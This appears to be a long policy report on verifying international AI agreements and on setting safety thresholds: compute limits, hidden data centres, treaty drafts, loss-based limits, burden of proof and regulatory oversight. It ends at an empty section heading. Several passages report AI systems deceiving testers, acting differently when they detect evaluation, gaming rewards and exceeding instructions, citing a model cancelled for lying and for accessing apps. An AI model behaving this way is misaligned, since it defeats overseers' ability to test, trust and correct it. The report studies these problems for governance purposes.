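The comparison between nuclear inspection and AI oversight has a political weakness that better tools would not fix. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and they open only the civilian plants they choose to inspectors. An AI inspectorate would have to start with those two countries, because nearly all frontier developers are based there.

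### Which tools carry over to AI

Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools and judged how hard each counterpart would be to build, who would have to agree to it and how long it would take. The ratings for the first three tools below are Krawec's.

| Nuclear tool | AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, patents and chip shipments, tagged by country and company | High feasibility, since nobody has to consent |
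| Voluntary extra reports | Companies disclose incidents, audits and results of attacks on their own models | Medium, since companies have to be willing |
| Inventory list | A confidential list of a data centre's chips, servers, networking and cooling equipment | Low, since it needs a central body that can demand the list |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on server racks, cameras in the halls | Would show whether anyone moved or opened the machines, but not what they computed |
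| Swabs | None | A model's abilities leave no physical residue |

The IAEA's public-information database collects new items twice a day and tags them automatically. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding each item. A research group could build a similar database for AI development without any government's permission, although Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete.

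These ratings measure how easily someone could adopt a tool, not how strong its evidence would be. Tools that are easier to adopt would generally provide weaker evidence. The public database is easy to build because it uses information that is already public. The inventory list would be much better evidence, but only a body with real power could demand it. Starting with the easiest tools would give researchers a useful overview of the industry but would verify little.

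Material accounting also fails for models themselves, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and creates no shortfall like the one left by removing 8 kg of plutonium from a store. Chips are better suited to accounting, and in one respect they are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items with serial numbers.

AI inspectors have no equivalent of the swabs that nuclear inspectors use to detect traces of nuclear material, because the same chips can run a translation model or one that helps design a virus. To find out what a model can do, inspectors would have to test it, but tests can miss hidden abilities, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

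AI methods also improve quickly, so any limit on computing goes out of date, whereas the IAEA has used its 8 kg figure for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train now would take 10^22 just over four years from now. If the requirement fell by a factor of six each year, the same drop would take about two and a half years.

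### Which agreements states could check

Researchers led from the University of Oxford asked in July 2025 which AI agreements states could verify. Their report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, gives these answers:

| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge | Knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
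| Share resources | AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an emergency in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on what the chips may compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Rules on how armed systems behave | Very limited | Limited |

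The "political limits" arise because a state that sends chips or knowledge abroad must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Joint projects avoid most of this difficulty because the partners can see what happens to their contributions.

To make their conclusions robust, the researchers made four pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may sharply increase what a fixed amount of computing can achieve. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. If any of these assumptions is wrong, verification becomes easier.

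They found two ways to check what a data centre computes without exposing its secrets. One relies on confidential computing, and the other on recording devices in the network, much like Cankaya's taps. In both cases, a second, neutral data centre would check the fingerprinted data against the rules. The rival states would build and guard the neutral site together, and neither could read the data inside. The researchers thought a focused effort might produce the network devices in as little as several months. New chip features would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace enough of the old ones.

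The "yes" for data centres is therefore a forecast about engineering work that has barely begun. The pilots under way in late 2026 cover a rack of chips and two servers. Weapons are harder to verify because they move around and armies want to keep their software secret, so the researchers expect only limited progress even with five years of work.

### How large would a hidden data centre be?

How easily an inspectorate could find a secret site depends mostly on the size of the training run there. The table's estimates are based on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed for 90 days. Each chip costs about $31,000, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

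| Operations in the training run | Chips | Power | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.5 megawatts | $10 million |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 4.5 megawatts | $100 million |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 45 megawatts | $1 billion |

The largest of these sites would use as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes. It would need a substation and rows of cooling units, which satellites can photograph. The smallest would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A state willing to wait could also use a quarter as many chips by running them for a year, and newer chips would need less power for the same work.

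Chip sales records are probably the best starting point, since few companies can make advanced chips. A verifier could add up the chips a country had bought and subtract those that inspectors had found or owners had scrapped. The remainder could still be dangerous. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

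Sales records become less useful when a country makes its own chips. In November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips that Washington lets it buy because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The location of a chip also does not show who is using it, because customers can rent chips in another country. New American restrictions that month covered overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing.

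Electricity records can point to a building that uses far more power than its stated purpose requires, unless the owner generates the power on site. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which thermal cameras on satellites may detect, so Krawec recommends research on thermal and radar images of data centres. A data centre inside a steelworks would be harder to notice, because the steelworks already uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat.

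Intelligence agencies can look for the people instead, by intercepting messages, recruiting staff or listening to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues would combine all these methods with challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a site at short notice, though someone must first have a reason to suspect the site.

If training can be scattered across many sites, as the Oxford researchers assume, the search becomes much harder. A state could divide a run of 10^26 operations among 100 sites of about 325 chips each, and no site would stand out on a satellite image. The state would still have to acquire more than 30,000 chips and keep many people quiet, so sales records and informants would matter more than satellite images.

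### Five kinds of international body

An IAEA for AI is only one of the designs under discussion, and some of the others need much less power.

| Body | What it could verify | Powers it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Whether published evidence supports a claim about risk | Few; access to confidential results would help |
| Standards and certification body | Whether companies or national regulators follow agreed procedures | Audit rights, and members willing to exclude those that fail |
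| Network of national institutes | What a model can do, if several institutes repeat a test | Access to models, and permission to share results |
| Inspectorate | Chip inventories, the use of declared data centres, suspicious sites | A treaty right of entry, secure equipment, and a way to report violations |
| US-China arrangement | Each side's declared sites | Reciprocal access, and a procedure for disputes |

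The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel assesses existing research, so it can tell governments when a company's safety claim goes beyond the evidence, but it cannot verify that the company ran the tests it described.

A certification body could copy the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits countries' aviation regulators instead of airlines. Other countries may then restrict flights from a country that does badly in its audit. An AI version could work the same way if large markets refused models from uncertified countries, although few governments could easily refuse the best American models.

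Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board has no legal powers and relies on its members to review one another and on national regulators to act.

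National institutes already have a network, and governments want to strengthen it. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), nine heads of state and government and nine companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to keep a shared public repository, which could include testing methods. If institutes in three countries got the same result, a sceptical government would not have to trust any one of them. But an institute can test only the models it receives, and a request like the one the White House made in September could leave the other institutes in a network without models to test.

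Only an inspectorate could look for violations that a state was trying to hide, but it would also require the most from its members. They would have to let inspectors in, give it intelligence about one another, and agree in advance how to respond to a violation.

A US-China arrangement would need only two signatures. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent, since American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites without an international agency. But other countries could continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years.

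### A treaty to halt the race

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one of the most detailed treaty proposals. The institute's leaders argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable until the world could safely resume development, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models in the meantime.

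The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold the first seats on its executive council. The main limits depend on the number of operations used in training:

- The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.
- For models that existed before the treaty, the ban on further training would start at 10^23.

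These limits are strict enough that they would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues set them low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, whether in one place or linked together, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips and would check whether they were being used to train models or only to run existing ones. The coalition would later develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips to reduce the need for inspections.

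The allowance for small clusters would make some violations hard for inspectors to detect. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would perform 10^23 operations in about six months, enough to reach the threshold for the ban on further training of older models. They would need about five years to reach 10^24. The coalition would have to catch illegal further training on such clusters by other means, such as informants.

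The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because more efficient algorithms would undermine a limit on computing. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but consider it necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough for verifiers to track using interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had broken the research ban.

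This is probably the weakest part of the plan. A researcher can develop an idea with a notebook and a few chips, and interviews would reveal less if AI agents did much of the work. The 2025 draft may also soon be too narrow. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can substantially automate AI research, a treaty has to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive checks than the draft contains. METR thinks Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

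The coalition would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, delay useful technology and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but argue that letting a handful of people control superintelligence would threaten freedom more. Readers who think the risk of extinction is tiny will find these drawbacks too great to justify, but the draft's verification methods are still useful to them because a treaty with much higher limits would need most of the same methods.

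### Where governments stood in late 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

The United Nations has mostly hosted discussions about AI. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to the subject, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September.

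Two days before that meeting, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses an agreed threshold of ability. The wording does not specify whether the institution would send inspectors or only publish methods for others to use.

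*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, had signed the call by 22 September. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan or India, so they were mostly calling for controls on companies outside their jurisdiction.

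The UK, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China again did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Andy Burnham, the UK's prime minister, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, told the Journal that the American president seemed to care only about beating China.

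The United States and China agreed to start new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials saw an advantage for Washington in learning about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably sees this as a reason for caution. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also lists American accusations of AI theft among the sources of mistrust.

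In September the US and China set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), the American side calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, while the Chinese side calls it AI. Bessent said before the November round that the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

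An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it verifies very little. If one side reports that it has lost control of a model, the other will probably believe it. If neither side reports anything, there may have been no incident, or one side may have hidden one.

At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails". Trump told NBC that they had not defined "minimum", and said the same day that he would not let strong regulations suppress the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Scott Bessent said they also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

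This second promise is worth having, but the Oxford researchers expect verification in this area to remain limited even after five years of work. Neither army is likely to let the other inspect its command software, and a log could record that an officer pressed a button but not whether the officer made the decision. Rules for data centres would eventually be easier to verify, but the two leaders announced none. They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

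### Does verification come before political will?

The Oxford researchers compare states to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that both sides limit their AI, but would rather race than be the only one to do so. If they cannot detect cheating, both race. Reliable verification would let each side limit its AI on the condition that the other does too. Shih and colleagues, a group of US-based, Chinese and other researchers, also argue that verification could allow more cooperation between the US and China.

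Others think the main obstacle is that governments don't want to stop. Verification is of no use if neither side would sign an agreement, and a government that wants to win the race may use doubts about verification as an excuse not to sign. The Oxford researchers and Scher and colleagues both accept that their plans need political will, which Scher and colleagues say does not exist yet.

Arms control offers evidence that verification matters but is not enough. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions has a worldwide network of sensors, which detected every test that North Korea announced. Yet the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Governments signed the 1972 convention on biological weapons without any system of inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret weapons programme.

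Fear led the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to a nuclear test ban in 1963, and the available methods of verification largely determined what it covered. Their scientists had been studying how to detect nuclear tests since 1958, but the two governments reached an agreement only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. They banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

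If an AI disaster frightened the US and Chinese governments in the same way, they would probably have to base their first agreement on what they could check within months. With the tools available in late 2026, that would mean declaring large data centres, counting the chips in them and letting inspectors visit. Limits on what the chips compute would have to wait for equipment that nobody has yet shown to work at scale. This is the best argument for funding that equipment before either government wants a treaty.

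## Which safety decisions can no measurement settle?

If inspectors could count every operation in every large data centre, they could tell whether a developer had stayed under a limit on training compute, but not whether the limit had made anyone safer. A law needs a rule that someone can check, such as "train with fewer than 10^26 operations", but its purpose is usually something nobody can measure directly, such as preventing a catastrophe. People have to choose the rule and decide what to do when it stops serving that purpose.

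### When a compute limit stops tracking danger

Lawmakers chose training compute because developers can calculate it before training starts, and because more of it used to mean a more capable model. That link is weakening. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to OpenAI's proposal for a different kind of limit by publishing figures on Anthropic's progress (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The fullest press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Kaplan sees better algorithms as the main source of recent gains in ability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run.

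California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, so a record-setting model could fall below it. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more.

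Compute limits may remain partly effective, because many new algorithms help most in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. A small developer who copied that method would gain much less than a frontier company.

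A limit on single training runs also does not cover most of what a company does with its chips, such as running experiments and generating training data. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

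### What else could a law limit?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits on pretraining loss. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

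where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p were always one half, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Loss has the advantage that it keeps falling after a model has passed every benchmark, and it can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Publishing it has a price, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands.

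Kaplan objects that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网 gives the loss of four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

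A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Scores on the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

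Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could make it look worse by changing how training ends, with little effect on the finished product, and customers wouldn't care. Kaplan also worries that developers under a loss limit would train smaller models with more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the one with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 for misalignment and the one with the strongest scored 2.67. This only weakly supports the argument, because the best-scoring model was also the most aware of being tested.

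A capability index measures the finished model, and a developer who wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or lie. But nobody can calculate the score until the model exists, and the score is imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a regulator with a limit of 155 could not be sure whether the model exceeded it. Anthropic's version relies mostly on private benchmarks, according to an online note titled *Epoch AI*, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

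Tests for a particular danger, such as whether a model can evade its monitors, come closer to the purpose of a safety law. But they cover only the dangers somebody thought of, and they have all the weaknesses of behavioural evaluations.

Governments could instead limit the research that makes models stronger. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips and disclose what share of the total went to capabilities research. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

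The auditors would still need a definition of capabilities research. A tool that finds faults in training rewards might make a model both safer and more useful, and companies would have a strong incentive to classify it as safety work. Limiting the share also does not limit the amount. You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, 20% of next year's total would be more than 66% of this year's.

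Kaplan would track several of these measures together, using loss as an early warning. This would make manipulation harder, but somebody would have to decide what to do when the measures disagreed.

### How much risk, and for whom?

Even a perfect measure of danger would not show how much danger to accept. Britain's workplace safety regulator has long treated a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death as the most that workers should normally face, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public. The stricter limit for the public reflects a judgement that people should face less risk when someone else imposes it on them for the benefit of others. Most of the people an AI-assisted epidemic might kill would be in that position, and many would live in countries with no say over the AI model.

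Developers currently decide mostly for themselves which risks are intolerable. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they specify in advance which model abilities would pose such a risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. Evaluators might then have novices attempt simulated steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without.

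Suppose that 4% of novices succeed unaided and 8% succeed with the model. The evaluators can make both figures more precise by recruiting more novices, but a larger sample won't settle whether doubling the success rate is intolerable. The company that decides this also profits from releasing the model.

### Who has to prove what?

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that takes some harmful action more than once in 10,000 tasks. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This doesn't establish whether the model complies, so the release has to wait if the developer must prove compliance, but can go ahead if the regulator must prove a violation.

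Governments have made both choices for other products. A company must show that a new drug works before selling it, whereas American regulators usually act against a dangerous toaster after it reaches the shops. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman favour something closer to the rule for drugs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they want shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each one. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, says that safety is up to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, but developers can have that responsibility without having to convince anyone before a release. Sacks also thinks that fear of AI is "becoming a panic".

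The burden of proof also affects how much testing developers do. They have a reason to keep testing until the answer is clear if an ambiguous result counts as a failure, and to stop early if it counts as a pass. When no rule covers the case, the developer's interpretation usually prevails because the developer controls the model. For example, METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, and METR had no power to enforce its interpretation.

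### Who may stop a model?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The model was also supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Its main fault was therefore closely related to the independence that was its main attraction. Testers could count how often it exceeded its instructions, but someone had to decide how much of this to accept from a more independent assistant.

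OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch for safety. But OpenAI set the safety standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so the case gives little reassurance that the same would happen under different management or if a stronger rival were a week from launching. Cancelling a release also doesn't settle whether staff may use the model.

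*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problems, while others want to stop training new models entirely. A third group would keep the best models for internal use, although an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Insiders have better access than any regulator is likely to get, and they still disagree about what to do.

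In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes moving part of the decision to government. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot verify that promise, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe.

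### How long should a developer wait?

The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is about ten working days, half of what the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Sixty days would leave time for a proper evaluation and perhaps for fixing the problems it finds.

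Longer waits put a developer at a greater disadvantage, especially if rivals don't wait too. On Anthropic's capability index, the score for the company's unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November. The latest public model at that point, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. If rivals improved at this pace, a developer that paused for three months could fall well behind.

A verifier could confirm the length of a waiting period from logs if the law defined when it began. Developers often keep training a model after it is good enough to use. They might describe a much stronger version as an update to a model that had already completed the 60-day wait, and the regulator would then have to decide how much change makes a model new.

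### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks calls Amodei's plan an obvious example. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses making small custom models cannot. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he also objects to a threshold of 10^25 operations because leading models use about 10^27, roughly 100 times as many.

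The argument about cost has some merit. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations on H100s costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. Even a limited audit, at perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, would be a significant expense for them but a trivial one for Anthropic. The comparison with leading models is weaker, because some Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed threshold. Small models can also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

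Some compromise is possible. In October, Sacks wrote that parts of an Anthropic-drafted bill could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Congress could exempt low-revenue companies, as California does for most of SB 53's duties, and accept the risk of missing a dangerous model from a small developer. Anthropic may sincerely fear an accident and also stand to gain from the law. Legislators can estimate who would pay under each version of the bill even though they can't measure Anthropic's motives.

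### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Sacks has also argued that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). This is true of a company acting alone, but that company would risk losing customers and staff to its competitors. An agreement among the companies to slow down would remove that risk but create a legal problem.

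The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four companies agree to hold back better models for three months, their customers lose the benefit of competition, much as they would if the companies had agreed to limit supply. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

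Companies may lawfully reach the same decision independently, and they may lobby together for a law that binds them all. Outsiders may struggle to distinguish either activity from an agreement between the companies. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. That alone does not prove an agreement, but a court would want to know what the companies had said to each other in private. Pachocki's proposal avoids part of the problem by having each developer adopt its limits individually.

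Verification makes an agreement to slow down more awkward under antitrust law, because companies would want proof that their rivals are complying, just as members of a price-fixing cartel do. A law requiring the delay would remove the need for an agreement. Congress could also exempt narrow safety discussions from antitrust law, provided that officials attend and the companies don't discuss prices, wages or customers. As a precedent, the government used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment in 2020.

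### Would better measurement end these disputes?

Some of these disputes persist only because the facts are missing. If every developer published the training compute of its leading models, Sacks and Anthropic would have little reason to argue about how far 10^25 lies below the frontier. Vague proposals cause trouble too. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, so opponents attack plans its supporters don't hold, and supporters promise benefits that may never come.

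A simple calculation shows how far better evidence could help. Suppose that a delay costs D, that it would prevent a disaster costing H, and that the disaster would otherwise happen with probability p. The delay is worthwhile if

p × H > D, or p > D/H

Two officials agree that a delay costs $100 million. One estimates that a disaster would cost $10 billion and would delay if its probability were above 1%. The other gives great weight to deaths abroad and to future generations, so puts the cost at $10 trillion and would delay if the probability were above 0.001%.

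If evaluators can say only that p is below 5%, the officials will probably spend their time arguing about the tests. Better tests would persuade both officials to delay if they put p at 3%, and to release if they put it at one in a million. People who expect better measurement to settle such disputes are right about these cases, which may be common. But if p turned out to be 0.1%, the officials would still disagree, and a more exact figure would not help, because they disagree about whose losses count and how much.

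Measurement is also falling behind the models. Kinniment and colleagues found some abilities increasingly hard to measure, including those that matter most for automated AI research, so regulators will probably have to make many decisions while p is still very uncertain.

### How can anyone check the overseers?

Nobody can prove that a regulator struck the right balance, but outsiders can check how it reached a decision. To do so, they need to see its reasons, its deadline, how each member voted, and whether anyone could appeal.

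A recorded vote can oblige officials to explain their decision even when it is not binding. In November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration asked an advisory committee whether there was good evidence that aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The agency approved the drug the following June, but because the vote was public, officials had to explain why they had gone against it. Three members of the committee resigned, and a congressional investigation later criticised the approval process.

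An AI regulator with the power to block a release would need to explain which evidence it relied on and what would change its decision. Without written reasons, a developer could not tell which fault to fix, and a court could not tell a safety decision from a political favour. Deadlines would prevent the regulator from blocking a release by never deciding. The law would also have to say whether a missed deadline means automatic approval, which would put the burden of proof on the regulator, or automatic refusal, which would put it on the developer.

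Appeals are harder to design for AI than for drugs, since a model may be obsolete before a court hears the case. A judge could review an emergency halt within days while the halt stayed in force. Both the judge and the regulator would need expert help. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency instead of stretching laws written for other industries.

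Secrecy limits oversight of these decisions, as with the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. Publishing that threshold might help an adversary, but the government could let a separate group of cleared experts review each decision and publish how often they disagreed with it. Companies have less justification for secrecy. Before testing its next model, OpenAI could publish the deception rate that would block a release and the names of the people who will decide. Afterwards, it could report how each of them voted.

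## How do technical and institutional checks work together?

If OpenAI published the deception rate that would block a release, outsiders would still need to know whether the model it tested was the one it released. A technical check can compare the tested and released models, but only if an institution has made the company provide the means to do so. For example, a rule might allow a developer to release a model widely only if that exact model has passed named tests. Baker and colleagues give a similar rule as an example of what states might want to verify.

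| Step | Technical check | Institution that makes it possible | Still taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the model | A hash of the weights, filters and settings | A regulator that requires the hash and keeps a register | That the developer hashed the right files |
| Run the tests | Evaluations with the guardrails off, then on | A law or contract that gives testers access and time | That the tests cover the real dangers and the model behaves normally during them |
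| Confirm that the released model is the tested one | Signed records from the servers | A right to demand those records, and a public log of test results | The maker of the secure hardware |
| Find unreported models | Chip accounting and power readings | Registration of large training runs, and protection for whistleblowers | That nobody has a large hidden stock of chips |
| Act on a failure | Almost none so far | A body with the power to block a release | That the body will use its power |

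### Which model did the testers have?

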